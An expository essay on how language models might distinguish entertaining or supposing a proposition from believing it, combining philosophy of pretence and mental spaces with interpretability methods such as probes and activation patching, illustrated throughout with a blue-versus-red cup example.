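# How language models represent possibilities they consider without believing them

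## Considering a possibility without believing it

To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind without thereby judging it true or false. A juror can entertain the idea that a witness is lying before deciding whether he is, and a chess player can work out what would follow from a move she never makes. Someone who could think only what they already believed could not plan or follow an argument to a conclusion they reject. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that appears to show the same ability when they answer hypothetical questions, write fiction, and compare plans before recommending one. This does not establish that anything inside them corresponds to the difference between considering a possibility and accepting it.

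A model reads "In reality the cup is blue. Suppose the cup were red," along with a rule that blue cups go to Anna and red cups go to Ben. Asked who would get the cup in the supposed case, the model should answer Ben, so it needs *red* as a premise. Asked what colour the cup is, it should still answer blue. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports experiments on texts of nearly this form, which give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream or a hypothetical case ("If things were different, the cup would be…"). General knowledge favours neither blue nor red, so the model has to get the answer from the text. If the text instead supposed that Paris were in Italy, the model could draw on what it already knew about Paris.

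### Attitudes to a red cup

Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states propositional attitudes because each is a way of relating to a proposition, such as *the cup is red*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes the American logician C. S. Peirce as saying that the same proposition may be affirmed, doubted, wished or put as a question.

Entertaining a proposition, such as that a cup is red, requires only having it in mind. A person must do this to accept, reject or wonder about the proposition, but can do it without deciding whether the proposition is true. Supposing requires more. A person who supposes that the cup is red treats this as true for the sake of reasoning and draws conclusions from it, such as that Ben gets the cup. Those conclusions are conditional on the supposition, so the person drops them when they stop supposing it.

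Judgement is the act of taking a proposition to be true on a particular occasion. The logician Gottlob Frege described it as a step from entertaining a thought to acknowledging its truth. Belief is a standing state, so a person who saw the blue cup yesterday believes that it is blue even while asleep. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a neural network would encode currently active attitudes in its momentary activity and standing ones in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The cup example does not fit this division well, because a model reading about the cup for the first time has nothing about it in its weights, and whatever "belief" it has about the colour lasts only as long as the text stays in its input. People can judge something true without clearly believing it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*,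 discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they thought otherwise. He holds that it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they do not.

A person may also give a proposition a probability, which philosophers call a credence. If the cup is in a dark cupboard and is equally likely to be any of four colours, a sensible credence in *red* is 0.25, which is neither belief nor disbelief. Some philosophers hold that outright belief and credence both exist and that neither reduces to the other, a view that *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* calls doxastic dualism. Supposition is independent of credence. A person can suppose that the cup is red while being certain that it is blue, and supposing this should not raise their credence in *red*.

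Weighing an option is different again, because an option is something one can do. Painting the cup red is an option for its owner, and answering "red" is an option for a model asked about the cup. A system can represent an answer it could give without giving it. An option also differs from a desire, since one can weigh an action without wanting to take it.

These boundaries are not settled even for human minds. Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, argues that entertaining seems to resist analysis in terms of belief and desire, and calls his own account only "very first steps". Researchers also dispute whether language models have mental states at all. Much of the work on the models' internals can proceed without an answer if "belief" and "supposition" refer to roles that a state plays in producing behaviour, as they do here.

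### How "if" puts a claim forward without asserting it

Ordinary conditionals show that the distinction exists in language as well as in psychology. Someone who says "If the cup is red, it goes to Ben" asserts the whole conditional without asserting that the cup is red. A listener cannot tell from the conditional whether the speaker thinks it is.

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, called this the Frege point: a proposition can occur now asserted, now unasserted, and still be recognisably the same proposition. His main argument comes from *modus ponens*, the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". Take the cup:

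- If the cup is red, it goes to Ben.
- The cup is red.
- Therefore it goes to Ben.

The words "the cup is red" are not asserted in the argument's first line, but they are in the second. If asserting them changed their meaning, the two lines would be about different things and the conclusion would not follow. It does follow, so the content must be the same in both lines. Gilbert Ryle had objected that an unasserted statement is close to a contradiction in terms. Geach replied that the fault lay in the word "statement", and that the difficulty disappears if one speaks instead of propositions, which a speaker may or may not assert. "Or" works the same way. Someone who says that the cup is red or green asserts neither colour, but the truth of the whole depends on the truth of the parts, so the parts must be true or false even if no one asserts them.

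Geach also noticed that ordinary language has no regular sign of assertion. "It is true that" isn't one, because it can also appear inside an if-clause. English does have contexts that cancel assertion, and "if" is the plainest of them. A listener who misses that word may take the rest of the clause for a claim. But "if" doesn't cancel every commitment inside its clause. "If Anna is aware of the fact that the cup is red, she will complain" still commits the speaker to the cup being red, because of the phrase "the fact that". A language model has only the text, so it must use the words around a clause to work out whether the clause is asserted. A component that responded only to *cup* together with *red* would respond the same way to a report that the cup is red and a supposition that it is.

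Geach took a rival view from Spinoza, on which a thought carries assent by default and loses it only by becoming part of a larger thought. In Spinoza's example, a boy who thinks only of a winged horse, and knows nothing that rules it out, cannot help assenting to it. On the other view, propositions have no force of their own and judgement adds it from outside, as a symposium summary from the Collège de France (2021) puts it. Geach found Spinoza's idea neat but did not insist on it. The two views suggest different failures in the cup example. If "suppose" has to cancel an assent that would otherwise occur, a system that loses track of "suppose" ends up accepting that the cup is red. If assent needs a separate step, the same lapse might leave the system with no view about whether the cup is red.

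### The separate-workspace account

Research on pretend play produced one influential explanation of how people consider a possibility without believing it. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich proposed that the mind keeps possibilities separate from beliefs, in a workspace called the Possible World Box. Possibilities have the same format as beliefs, and the same inference mechanism operates on both, so a person who believes a cup is blue can reason just as competently about it being red. Reasoning in the workspace does not ordinarily change what the person believes, a property called containment. By a "box" Nichols and Stich mean a group of states that share a causal role, and they say explicitly that these states need not share a location in the brain. Experiments can test whether the account also applies to language models. If it does, a model supposing that a blue cup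 is red should represent *blue* and *red* in forms that the same reasoning can use, treat *red* as a supposition and not as a fact, and still answer *blue* about the real cup after reasoning about *red*.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, the small open model on which Steele and colleagues did most of their work, has 36. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer ℓ computes

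u⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾ + Attention(h⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾, earlier tokens)

h⁽ℓ⁾ = u⁽ℓ⁾ + MLP(u⁽ℓ⁾)

The vector h⁽ℓ⁾ is a token's activation at layer ℓ. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads from and writes to. Through attention, the word "red" can affect what the model computes several tokens later, at the end of a question about the cup.

To produce the next token, the model converts the last token's activation vector at the top layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax rule: p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If "blue" has a logit three points above "red", "blue" is about twenty times as probable. If these were the only two words available, the split would be 95% to 5%. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the output step receives only this top-layer vector. Information about the cup can therefore affect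 the next word only through that vector.

These percentages are probabilities of words, and it is usually a mistake to treat them as credences. After "Suppose the cup were", a model may give "red" a high probability because similar texts continue that way, even if it would answer "blue" to every question about the actual cup. A probability of five per cent on "red" might reflect some uncertainty about the cup, but it might equally reflect the chance that the text goes on to mention something red.

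### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run many texts through the model, store the activation h at a chosen token and layer, and label each text by the property of interest, such as whether the supposed colour is red. They then fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for red and negative otherwise. If the scores are right on texts not used in the fitting, the information is linearly decodable from the activation.

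Steele and colleagues trained such probes on Qwen2.5-3B, with 240 texts per condition and four possible colours. They gave the cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentioned it once more ("Consider the cup") and recorded the activation at that last word. This single activation encoded both colours. The probes recovered the real colour with an accuracy of 0.96 and the painted one with 0.94, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Across nine kinds of non-actual context, including hypotheticals, accuracy on the alternative colour ranged from 0.89 to 0.95.

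High probe accuracy can mislead even about what information a model contains, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which researchers assign labels to words at random. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is very weak evidence about the model.

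In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations during a run and record what happens to the output. They can delete part of an activation (ablation), add a chosen direction to it (steering), or copy in a piece from a run on another text (patching). A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), gives a simple case of patching. A model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". The experimenters then copy one narrow slice of activation from a run on a second text, in which the colour is red, into the run on the blue text, and leave everything else alone. The answer changes to "red", which is good evidence that the slice carries the colour in a form that affects the answer.

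Interventions need controls as much as probes do, because a hard enough push in almost any direction will change some answers. When Steele and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B along the average difference between the two colour contexts, 48% of answers flipped, but twenty random directions of the same size flipped between 16% and 58%. Steering along this difference therefore did no better than steering at random, even though the two colours were almost perfectly readable. Directions that the researchers optimised for the task did control the answer, so the problem was the hand-built direction, not intervention itself. However, as the companion paper acknowledges, optimisation may find a direction that changes the output without finding the mechanism that the model normally uses.

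### Readable information and used information

A probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. For example, a model's activation might have only two coordinates, x and y. When the text says that the real cup is blue, the activation is (1, 4); when it says red, the activation is (−1, −4). A probe could read the colour from either coordinate, but the output step uses only x. The logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red" is 3x, and y has no further effect.

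A probe trained on these activations will give y more weight than x because the two cases differ more in y. The direction that best separates the cases gives the score (x + 4y)/17, which is 1 for every blue cup and −1 for every red one, so the probe classifies every cup correctly. We can now change one coordinate of a blue-cup activation at a time.

| Activation after the change | Probe score | Logit of "blue" minus logit of "red" | Probability of "blue" |
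|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), no change | 1.00 | 3 | 95% |
| (1, 0), y removed | 0.06 | 3 | 95% |
| (0, 4), x removed | 0.94 | 0 | 50% |
| (−1, 4), x reversed | 0.88 | −3 | 5% |

Removing y almost completely ruins the probe's score but doesn't change the model's answer. Reversing x changes the answer to "red", but the probe still classifies the cup as blue. The probe's perfect accuracy before these changes did not reveal that it relies on y while the answer depends on x.

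Probes can also decode information from real networks that the networks barely use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode depth, distance and the bracket at the top of the stack (the latest one still open). Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the top bracket made performance collapse. These results are not fully comparable, because deleting a direction and blocking attention are different operations. A model can also use information that a probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects and found that middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. Final-layer activations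 at the object positions gave the count accurately but did not influence the answer. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

The evidence is thinner for truth, the property that matters most to questions about belief. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is told to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. Twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of answers,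 and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The study covers one model and the gap is modest, though the order was the same in all five repetitions. The result looks like a much weaker version of the table above, with the probe drawing partly on features the model uses and partly on features it doesn't.

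A finding that a model uses a colour should also specify what the model uses it for, because the same information can affect one task and not another. With a sorting rule like the one that assigns cups to Anna and Ben, Steele and colleagues found a part of Qwen2.5-3B's activation that changed the reported colour in every test but never changed who got the cup.

### What an active concept leaves open

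Much interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, aims to list the concepts active in a model as it runs. If *cup* and *red* are active, the list is the same whether the model has judged that the cup is red, is reasoning from the supposition that it is, is representing "red" as an answer it could give, or is processing the sentence "The cup is not red".

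Chalmers points out that a tool that finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model cannot distinguish an instruction to kill people from an instruction not to, so a list of active concepts does not show which proposition the model represents. Even when the proposition is known, the model's attitude toward it may not be. A model that represents members of some group being denied loans may have an accurate picture of lending, or it may have their exclusion as a goal. Anyone deciding whether to let the model assess loan applications needs to know which is the case. Probes trained on true and false statements help identify belief-like states, but Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities without independent information about them.

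The toy model shows that we also need evidence about effects. Finding *red* in the activations after "Suppose the cup were red" is compatible with every attitude on the list. Replacing *red* with *green* during the run, then asking about both the supposed cup and the real one, would be more informative. If the answer about the supposed cup changed to green while the answer about the real cup stayed blue, *red* would have been functioning as a supposition. If both answers changed, the model would not have been keeping the supposed cup separate from the real one.

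## The separate-workspace account and what it predicts for a language model

To tell whether *red* functions as a supposition in a model, researchers need a theory of what suppositions do. The most detailed theories come from research on pretend play. A pretending child has to keep track of two versions of one situation, and her behaviour gives some evidence of how she does it.

### What a theory of pretence has to explain

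Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending does not undermine a child's understanding of the world. A two-year-old is still learning what telephones are, but she can talk into a banana without concluding that some bananas are telephones. In Leslie's tea-party experiment, a child pretends to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back, then asks which cup is full and which is empty, though both have been empty throughout. Langland-Hassan reports in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* that all ten two-year-olds identified the cup that had been turned over as the empty one.

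Nichols and Stich gave ten college students written descriptions of scenes and filmed them acting the scenes out. They acknowledge that this was a way of collecting examples, not a controlled experiment. One "cashier" charged $4.85 for an order, took $20 in play money and correctly gave $15.15 in change. A "waiter" handed his customer an imaginary sword to cut lamb chops with and later pretended to behead another diner with it, though nothing in the premise of a fancy restaurant implied this. A student pretending to hear a burglar touched 9-1-1 on a real telephone without pressing the buttons. When Nichols and Stich asked the students whether they had ever thought they were really in a restaurant, they all said no.

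So pretenders reason in an orderly way from premises they don't believe, and they also invent freely. They act on the pretence, but only to a limited extent. Afterwards they remember what they pretended without believing it happened.

### Inside the Possible World Box

On Nichols and Stich's theory, the tea party begins when the child's mind puts a premise, roughly *we are going to have a tea party*, into the Possible World Box. Very little follows from this premise alone, so the mind also copies in the child's beliefs, including the belief that liquid spills from upturned cups. But she also believes that the cups are empty, which contradicts the pretence that they are full.

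Nichols and Stich propose that such contradictions are removed by a mechanism they call the UpDater, which people already need for revising their beliefs. In their example, Nichols hears a teddy bear hit the floor, followed by giggling, and gives up his belief that his baby is asleep. In the box, the UpDater treats the premise as it would new information, changing or deleting whatever conflicts with it. The ordinary inference mechanism then draws conclusions from what remains. When the experimenter turns the green cup over, it adds *the green cup is empty*.

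Let B be a person's beliefs and B∗p what those beliefs would become if she learned that p. While she supposes p, the box holds B∗p and B does not change. For any q in B∗p, she can then come to believe that if p were true, q would be true.

Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the UpDater finds the beliefs it should change. This is a large gap, because much of hypothetical reasoning consists of finding those beliefs. They argue that some mechanism must do it, since people revise their beliefs quickly and reasonably well. They posit another mechanism, the Script Elaborator, for inventions such as the waiter's sword, but say even less about how it works.

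The theory also has to explain why pretenders act. One proposal is that they have imaginary desires as well as imaginary beliefs. Nichols and Stich object that a child who had an imaginary desire for pie and an imaginary belief that a lump of mud was a pie ought to eat the mud. A person can also pretend to be a dead cat, which has no desires. They think the pretender has a real desire to behave somewhat as a dead cat would, and real beliefs of the form "if I were a dead cat, I would lie still". The contents of the box affect behaviour by supplying these conditional beliefs. The student with the telephone believed that she would call the police if there were a burglar, but she also really wanted not to bring them to the laboratory.

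### Marks instead of boxes

In Leslie's own theory, which has no box, the mind makes "decoupled" copies of its ordinary representations and marks them, as if with quotation marks, so that they lose their usual effects. Nichols and Stich reply that this is their theory in a different notation, because a box is only a way of grouping representations that have different effects from the rest. In *The pretense debate*, Stich and Tarzia (2015) repeat the point and add that the two theories agree completely about how pretenders keep pretence apart from belief.

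Nichols and Stich also disagree with Leslie about a second part of his theory. He holds that the child's representation has the form *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*, so she needs a concept of pretending in order to pretend. His main evidence is that children begin to pretend alone and to recognise pretence in others at the same age, around two. Friedman and Leslie (2007) trace both abilities to a single innate concept. Nichols and Stich object that a child can want water without having a concept of wanting, and they see no reason why pretending should be different. In *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, Leslie (2002) answers that people pretend deliberately, whereas beliefs happen to them. He argues that a deliberate action needs a representation of its goal, so a child who sets out to pretend must represent pretending, just as one who sets out to tie her laces must represent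 tying laces.

This argument is unresolved. Nichols and Stich said that children recognise pretence by noticing that someone is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if p were true. Friedman and Leslie pointed out that a mother who swats a crumb she mistakes for a fly also fits this description, but she isn't pretending. Stich and Tarzia accept that the original theory cannot explain how children recognise pretence, and offer a revised one. They also argue that an innate concept doesn't explain pretence until someone says how it enables a child to recognise or produce it.

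For a language model, the dispute is over whether "supposed" is part of the content the model represents or a way of processing that content. A model needs some representation of supposing to understand "Anna supposes that the cup is red". It might use the same representation to reason from "Suppose the cup were red", which would fit Leslie's theory. If researchers could disable the model's understanding of sentences about supposing without impairing its reasoning from suppositions, or the reverse, that would favour Nichols and Stich.

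### Beliefs and desires alone

Langland-Hassan argues that beliefs and desires can explain pretence without a box or marks. On his account, the child believes that the experimenter has started a game of acting as if they were at a tea party, and she wants to play. She also believes that if he had poured tea into both cups and turned over the green one, the green one would now be empty. These beliefs and her desire to play are enough to make her point to the green cup. She never represents the cups as full, and neither belief contradicts her belief that both cups are empty, so her mind doesn't need to keep them separate from it.

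The natural objection is that the child must get her conditional beliefs from somewhere, and that she finds out what would happen if p by representing p and seeing what follows. Langland-Hassan replies that anything that follows from p in the box does so because the child already has general beliefs about situations like p. If she has these beliefs, wanting to know what would happen is enough to make her retrieve them, so she doesn't need to put p in the box. If she lacks them, putting p there won't help.

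Elementary logic gives Langland-Hassan some support. By the deduction theorem, q follows from a set of beliefs B together with p exactly when "if p, then q" follows from B alone. A system that temporarily assumes p and a system that only derives conditionals can therefore reach equivalent conclusions. But the theorem doesn't help when B already contains "not p", as it does in pretence, because in classical logic "if p, then q" then follows for every q. To avoid this, the child in his account has to retrieve her beliefs about spilling and disregard her belief that the cups are empty. His theory therefore removes the box but still needs a way to filter beliefs, which is the job Nichols and Stich give to the UpDater.

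A language model's answers alone are unlikely to settle which theory fits it, but the steps by which it reaches them might. If the model works out who gets the supposed red cup by the same steps it uses for a real one, with *red* in place of *blue*, it is reasoning as Nichols and Stich describe. If Langland-Hassan's theory fits, we would expect the model to include the condition "if the cup were red" in what it represents at every step.

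### Fauconnier's mental spaces

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier started from language instead of play. In *Mental Spaces* (1985), he proposed that a listener builds a small, partial model of a situation, called a mental space, for each context a speaker introduces. "In the painting", "Anna believes", "last year" and "if" all open new spaces, and links connect each object to its counterparts in other spaces. This explains why "In the painting, the blue cup is red" is not a contradiction. The listener identifies the real cup as the blue one and takes its painted counterpart to be red. A new space also inherits facts from the space it came from unless something contradicts them, much as the Possible World Box inherits beliefs that pass the UpDater.

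The main difficulty is that the theory uses one operation for fiction, belief, time and hypothesis, which leaves out what makes them different. Someone who accepts "Last year the cup was red" believes something about the past, but someone who accepts "Suppose the cup were red" need not believe anything new about the cup. The theory also doesn't explain why people act on beliefs but mostly not on stories. A defender can reply that mental spaces are meant to explain how people follow a conversation, and that some other mechanism determines which spaces they believe. That division may suit a language model well, since its only information about the cup comes from a text.

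Fauconnier's theory also suggests a check on any apparent discovery of a Possible World Box. Researchers who find machinery that separates an object's supposed colour from its real one should test whether it also separates the object's colour last year from its colour this year. If it does, the machinery keeps contexts apart but does not mark content as unbelieved.

### From pretence to options

The philosopher Gregory Currie has argued that imagination exists to test possible courses of action. Nichols and Stich consider this too narrow, because people can also use imagination to work out what heavy rain would do to their house, which is not a course of action. They still include conditional planning among the uses of the Possible World Box. For example, the owner of the blue cup could put *I paint the cup red* into the box and conclude that the cup would then go to Ben.

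This gives her the consequences of only one option. To choose, she has to compare painting the cup with leaving it alone and decide which she prefers. In Nichols and Stich's theory, a separate system for practical reasoning does this, using her beliefs and desires. Options also differ from suppositions in what happens to them afterwards. If she decides to paint the cup, she makes the proposition true by acting on it, whereas a supposition about the cup's present colour becomes a belief only if she gets evidence for it.

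People can also have options in mind without using anything like the box. An experienced chess player may see two replies at once in a familiar position, before working out where either leads. A language model that gives "blue" a probability of 95% and "red" 5% has a second answer available in at least this sense, though it may have inferred nothing from that answer. The separate-workspace account therefore applies only to options whose consequences a system works out, so evidence that a model represents an answer it didn't give is not by itself evidence for the account.

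### Alternatives as low credences

Considering an alternative takes more than giving it a low credence. A system might have a single set of credences, say 0.95 that the cup is blue and 0.05 that it is red. Blue cups go to Anna and red ones to Ben, so its credence that Ben gets the cup is also 0.05. That is right for the real cup, but under the supposition that the cup is red, Ben certainly gets it. Raising the credence in *red* to 1 would give the right answer under that supposition but make the system wrong about the real cup.

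The standard remedy is conditional probability:

P(Ben | red) = P(Ben and red) / P(red) = 0.05 / 0.05 = 1

The calculation treats *red* as certain and gives the right answer about the supposed cup, while the system's actual credence in *red* stays at 0.05. So supposing that the cup is red is something the system does with its credences, which is different from having a low credence. Keeping the supposition separate from the actual credence is most of what Nichols and Stich mean by a box.

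Conditional probability also fails when the system is certain that a premise is false. If it is certain that the cup is blue and supposes that the cup is red, the formula divides zero by zero, although people have no trouble supposing things they are sure are false. Conditional probability fails for some counterfactuals too. If a reliable note beside the cup reads "blue", someone who learns that the cup is red should conclude that the note is wrong, but someone who asks what would have happened if the cup had been red may conclude that the note would have read "red". Conditional probability, applied to everything the person knows, gives only the answer that the note is wrong. The UpDater has the same problem because it treats a premise much as it would treat new information, so Nichols and Stich's theory also needs amending to handle these counterfactuals.

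The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg has proposed a different kind of continuum, from imagining to believing. Liao and Doggett (2014), in *The Imagination Box*, discuss it using the actor Jim Carrey, who stayed in character for almost all of an 85-day film shoot and then had trouble shaking off the role. On Schellenberg's view, a deeply immersed actor is in a state partway between imagining and believing. This state differs from a middling credence because the actor need not think it 50% likely that he is the character. Liao and Doggett doubt that immersion shows that such in-between states exist. In their example, a mother reluctantly joins her daughter's game of cops and robbers and is gradually gripped by it. At first she believes that she is a mother pretending to be a cop, and by the end she imagines that she is a cop. Both her attitude and what she represents have changed, so a continuum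 of attitudes alone cannot explain the change. The same caution applies to a model that seems to drift from playing a character to believing what the character believes.

Experiments can distinguish the graded view from the separate-workspace account. If a supposition is only a low credence, its influence on reasoning should shrink as it becomes less plausible, but if it is a premise in a workspace, it should have its full effect however implausible it is.

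### Five predictions

The first prediction is that a model has some place or mark that distinguishes content it is considering from content it accepts. Any model that gives different answers about a cup's supposed and real colours trivially satisfies this, because something must differ between the two cases, even if it is only the word "suppose" in the input. The prediction is interesting only if one mark works across many topics. To test this, researchers could find a pattern of activation that separates suppositions from assertions about cups, add it to an assertion about a city, and see whether the model begins to treat the assertion as a supposition. If every topic needed its own pattern, there would be no general workspace. Finding supposed and real colours in the same part of the activations would not count against the account, since the workspace need not be a location.

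The account also predicts that suppositions share a format with beliefs, so that the same inferences work on both. Researchers could take the difference in activation between "red" and "blue" in factual texts and use it to change a supposed cup from red to blue. The model should then send the supposed cup to Anna, as it would a real blue one. Steele and colleagues have already found evidence that Qwen2.5-3B uses one format for colours across many kinds of context. Finding two unrelated formats would count against the account. So would finding a model that reliably draws a conclusion from a fact but cannot draw it from the same content as a supposition, provided the content is equally familiar in both cases. A positive result would not favour Nichols and Stich's theory over Leslie's or Fauconnier's, which also give reason to expect a shared format.

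If containment holds, the model's answers about the real cup will be the same after it has reasoned about a red one. Nichols and Stich allow that imagining leaves some traces, since people remember what they imagined, form conditional beliefs from it, and can feel real fear at an imaginary danger. So containment has not failed if the model later reports having considered a red cup. A rise in the probability of the word "red" is ambiguous, because mentioning a word can make it more likely to recur for reasons unrelated to belief. A fair experiment would compare the supposition with a second text that mentions "red" equally often without supposing anything about the cup. Containment would have failed if the supposition made the model more likely than the second text did to call the real cup red or to send it to Ben.

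A supposition should also persist until the text drops it. The child at the tea party has to keep treating the cups as full until the experimenter turns one over. A model should likewise keep using *red* through several sentences about other things, then stop when the text returns to reality. Losing the premise early or keeping it too long would count against the account. How the premise persists is harder to establish, since a model can attend to the word "suppose" again at every later token and may never store anything. Researchers could test this by letting the model conclude that Ben gets the cup, blocking its attention to the original supposition, and asking a further question that depends on Ben having it. If the model still answered correctly, and still said that the real cup was Anna's, it would have stored the conclusion as a conditional one. If it failed, the model would be relying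 heavily on the text to hold what the account says a workspace holds.

Finally, supposed content should influence choices through conditional beliefs. The owner of the blue cup wants Anna to have it, doesn't care about its colour, and asks a model whether to paint it red. The model supposes that she paints it, infers that it would then go to Ben, and should advise her not to. Intervening on the model to change the inferred recipient from Ben to Anna should change the advice. Changing the supposed colour while holding the recipient fixed should have no effect, and if it did, the colour would be affecting the advice by some other route. A model in charge of deliveries could fail more plainly, by sending the real cup to Ben after merely supposing that it was red.

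### Logging a model's attitudes

Testing these predictions requires evidence about attitudes, which Chalmers wants interpretability research to provide. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a system that would record an AI's propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log shows that the program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 would win, adopts this move as a goal, and makes the move. A list of active concepts would not show when the program was only working out what the move would do and when it had decided to make it.

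The log has the same structure as Nichols and Stich's explanation of pretence, in which a conditional belief and a goal together produce an action, but it doesn't record moves the program considered and rejected. Chalmers counts supposition as an attitude, and gives the example of supposing that it is raining in order to conclude that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled. A log that included suppositions would show the alternatives as well as the choice. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work Chalmers builds on, included only beliefs and desires in his own version and hoped they would be enough to account for other attitudes. If Langland-Hassan is right, conditional beliefs would cover supposition, so Lewis's restriction would not leave it out.

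A log of a system's attitudes can't be complete if a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes or the most significant ones. It is also unclear how to identify a supposition. Theories of what mental states represent usually appeal to information, meaning what a state correlates with, or to use, meaning what it causes. Correlation works reasonably well for perception, but the state of supposing that there is a red cup doesn't correlate with the presence of one, only with words such as "suppose". To show that a model is supposing something, researchers therefore have to look mainly at what its internal states cause.

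### From standards for belief to standards for supposition

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for deciding when something inside a model deserves to count as a belief. With people, one can use money. If a forecaster who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars when the event happens and 1 − x² when it doesn't, someone whose credence is c expects to receive

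c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)[1 − x²]

The derivative with respect to x is 2(c − x), so she does best by announcing x = c, her actual credence. A language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations in ways they can't with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a tag that the model attaches to sentences and uses to choose its output.

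They set four standards for such a representation. It should be accurate, matching the truth on matters where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that high confidence that the cup is blue goes with low confidence that it isn't. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. For example, if a probe is right about every cup but reads a coordinate with no effect on the answer, the representation it has found is accurate but doesn't meet the standard of use.

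Similar standards for supposition are possible, but each needs changing. Bets are even less help here, because a bet on what happens if the cup is red would have to be cancelled if the cup turned out to be blue. The accuracy standard should be replaced by a requirement that the representation match what the text supposes, whether or not it is true. Coherence should mean that the model's conclusions follow from the premise and the beliefs it retains under that premise. It should not require simple consistency, since a mathematician may suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to reach a contradiction.

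Uniformity would require the same representation to work across topics and for "suppose", "if" and "imagine". Nichols and Stich's theory extends it to pretence, but a representation that also covered last year's colours would be too broad to mark supposition. The use criterion needs the largest change, because the representation must affect answers about the supposed case without affecting answers about the real one. Belief has no such restriction, since people use what they believe everywhere, including as background for their suppositions. A credence of 0.05 in *red* would fail both parts of the requirement, because it is too weak to settle who gets the supposed cup and still slightly affects expectations about the real one.

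These standards do not carry over to options. When a model has only thought of an option, there is no fact for its representation to match, and there may be no text that stipulates it. The nearest equivalent to accuracy is that the model could carry out the option. The model would count as using the representation if changing it, or changing the value the model puts on the option, can change what the model chooses.

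## Behavioural tests of reasoning from premises a model rejects

A model that can suppose something should be able to reason from a premise it would call false. Researchers can test this from outputs alone by giving the model a false premise and checking whether its conclusion follows from that premise or from what it already knew. The cup example is of limited use here because the model has no prior knowledge of the cup's colour to override. Most behavioural studies use premises that conflict with general knowledge, such as "cats are vegetarians".

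### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. "All cups are metal; everything metal floats; so all cups float" is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. "All cups are containers; some containers are breakable; so some cups are breakable" has a believable conclusion but is invalid, since the breakable containers might all be vases. People often judge such arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) cites experiments in which people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though less often. The language models of 2022 showed a similar pattern.

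Later models still show belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested, and in 2026 the bias was the subject of a research competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entrant's report, the dataset has 960 syllogisms, divided equally among valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable, so a system that judged validity only by whether the conclusion was believable would get half of them right.

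The organisers measure a "content effect". They compare accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments with validity balanced, compare valid and invalid arguments with plausibility balanced, and average the differences. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), from another entrant, gives the formula for the combined score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If the content effect is in percentage points, an effect of one point lowers the score by about 41%, so the ranking depends heavily on small differences in bias. Both entrants combined a language model with symbolic logic software, so their scores don't measure what the language model can do alone.

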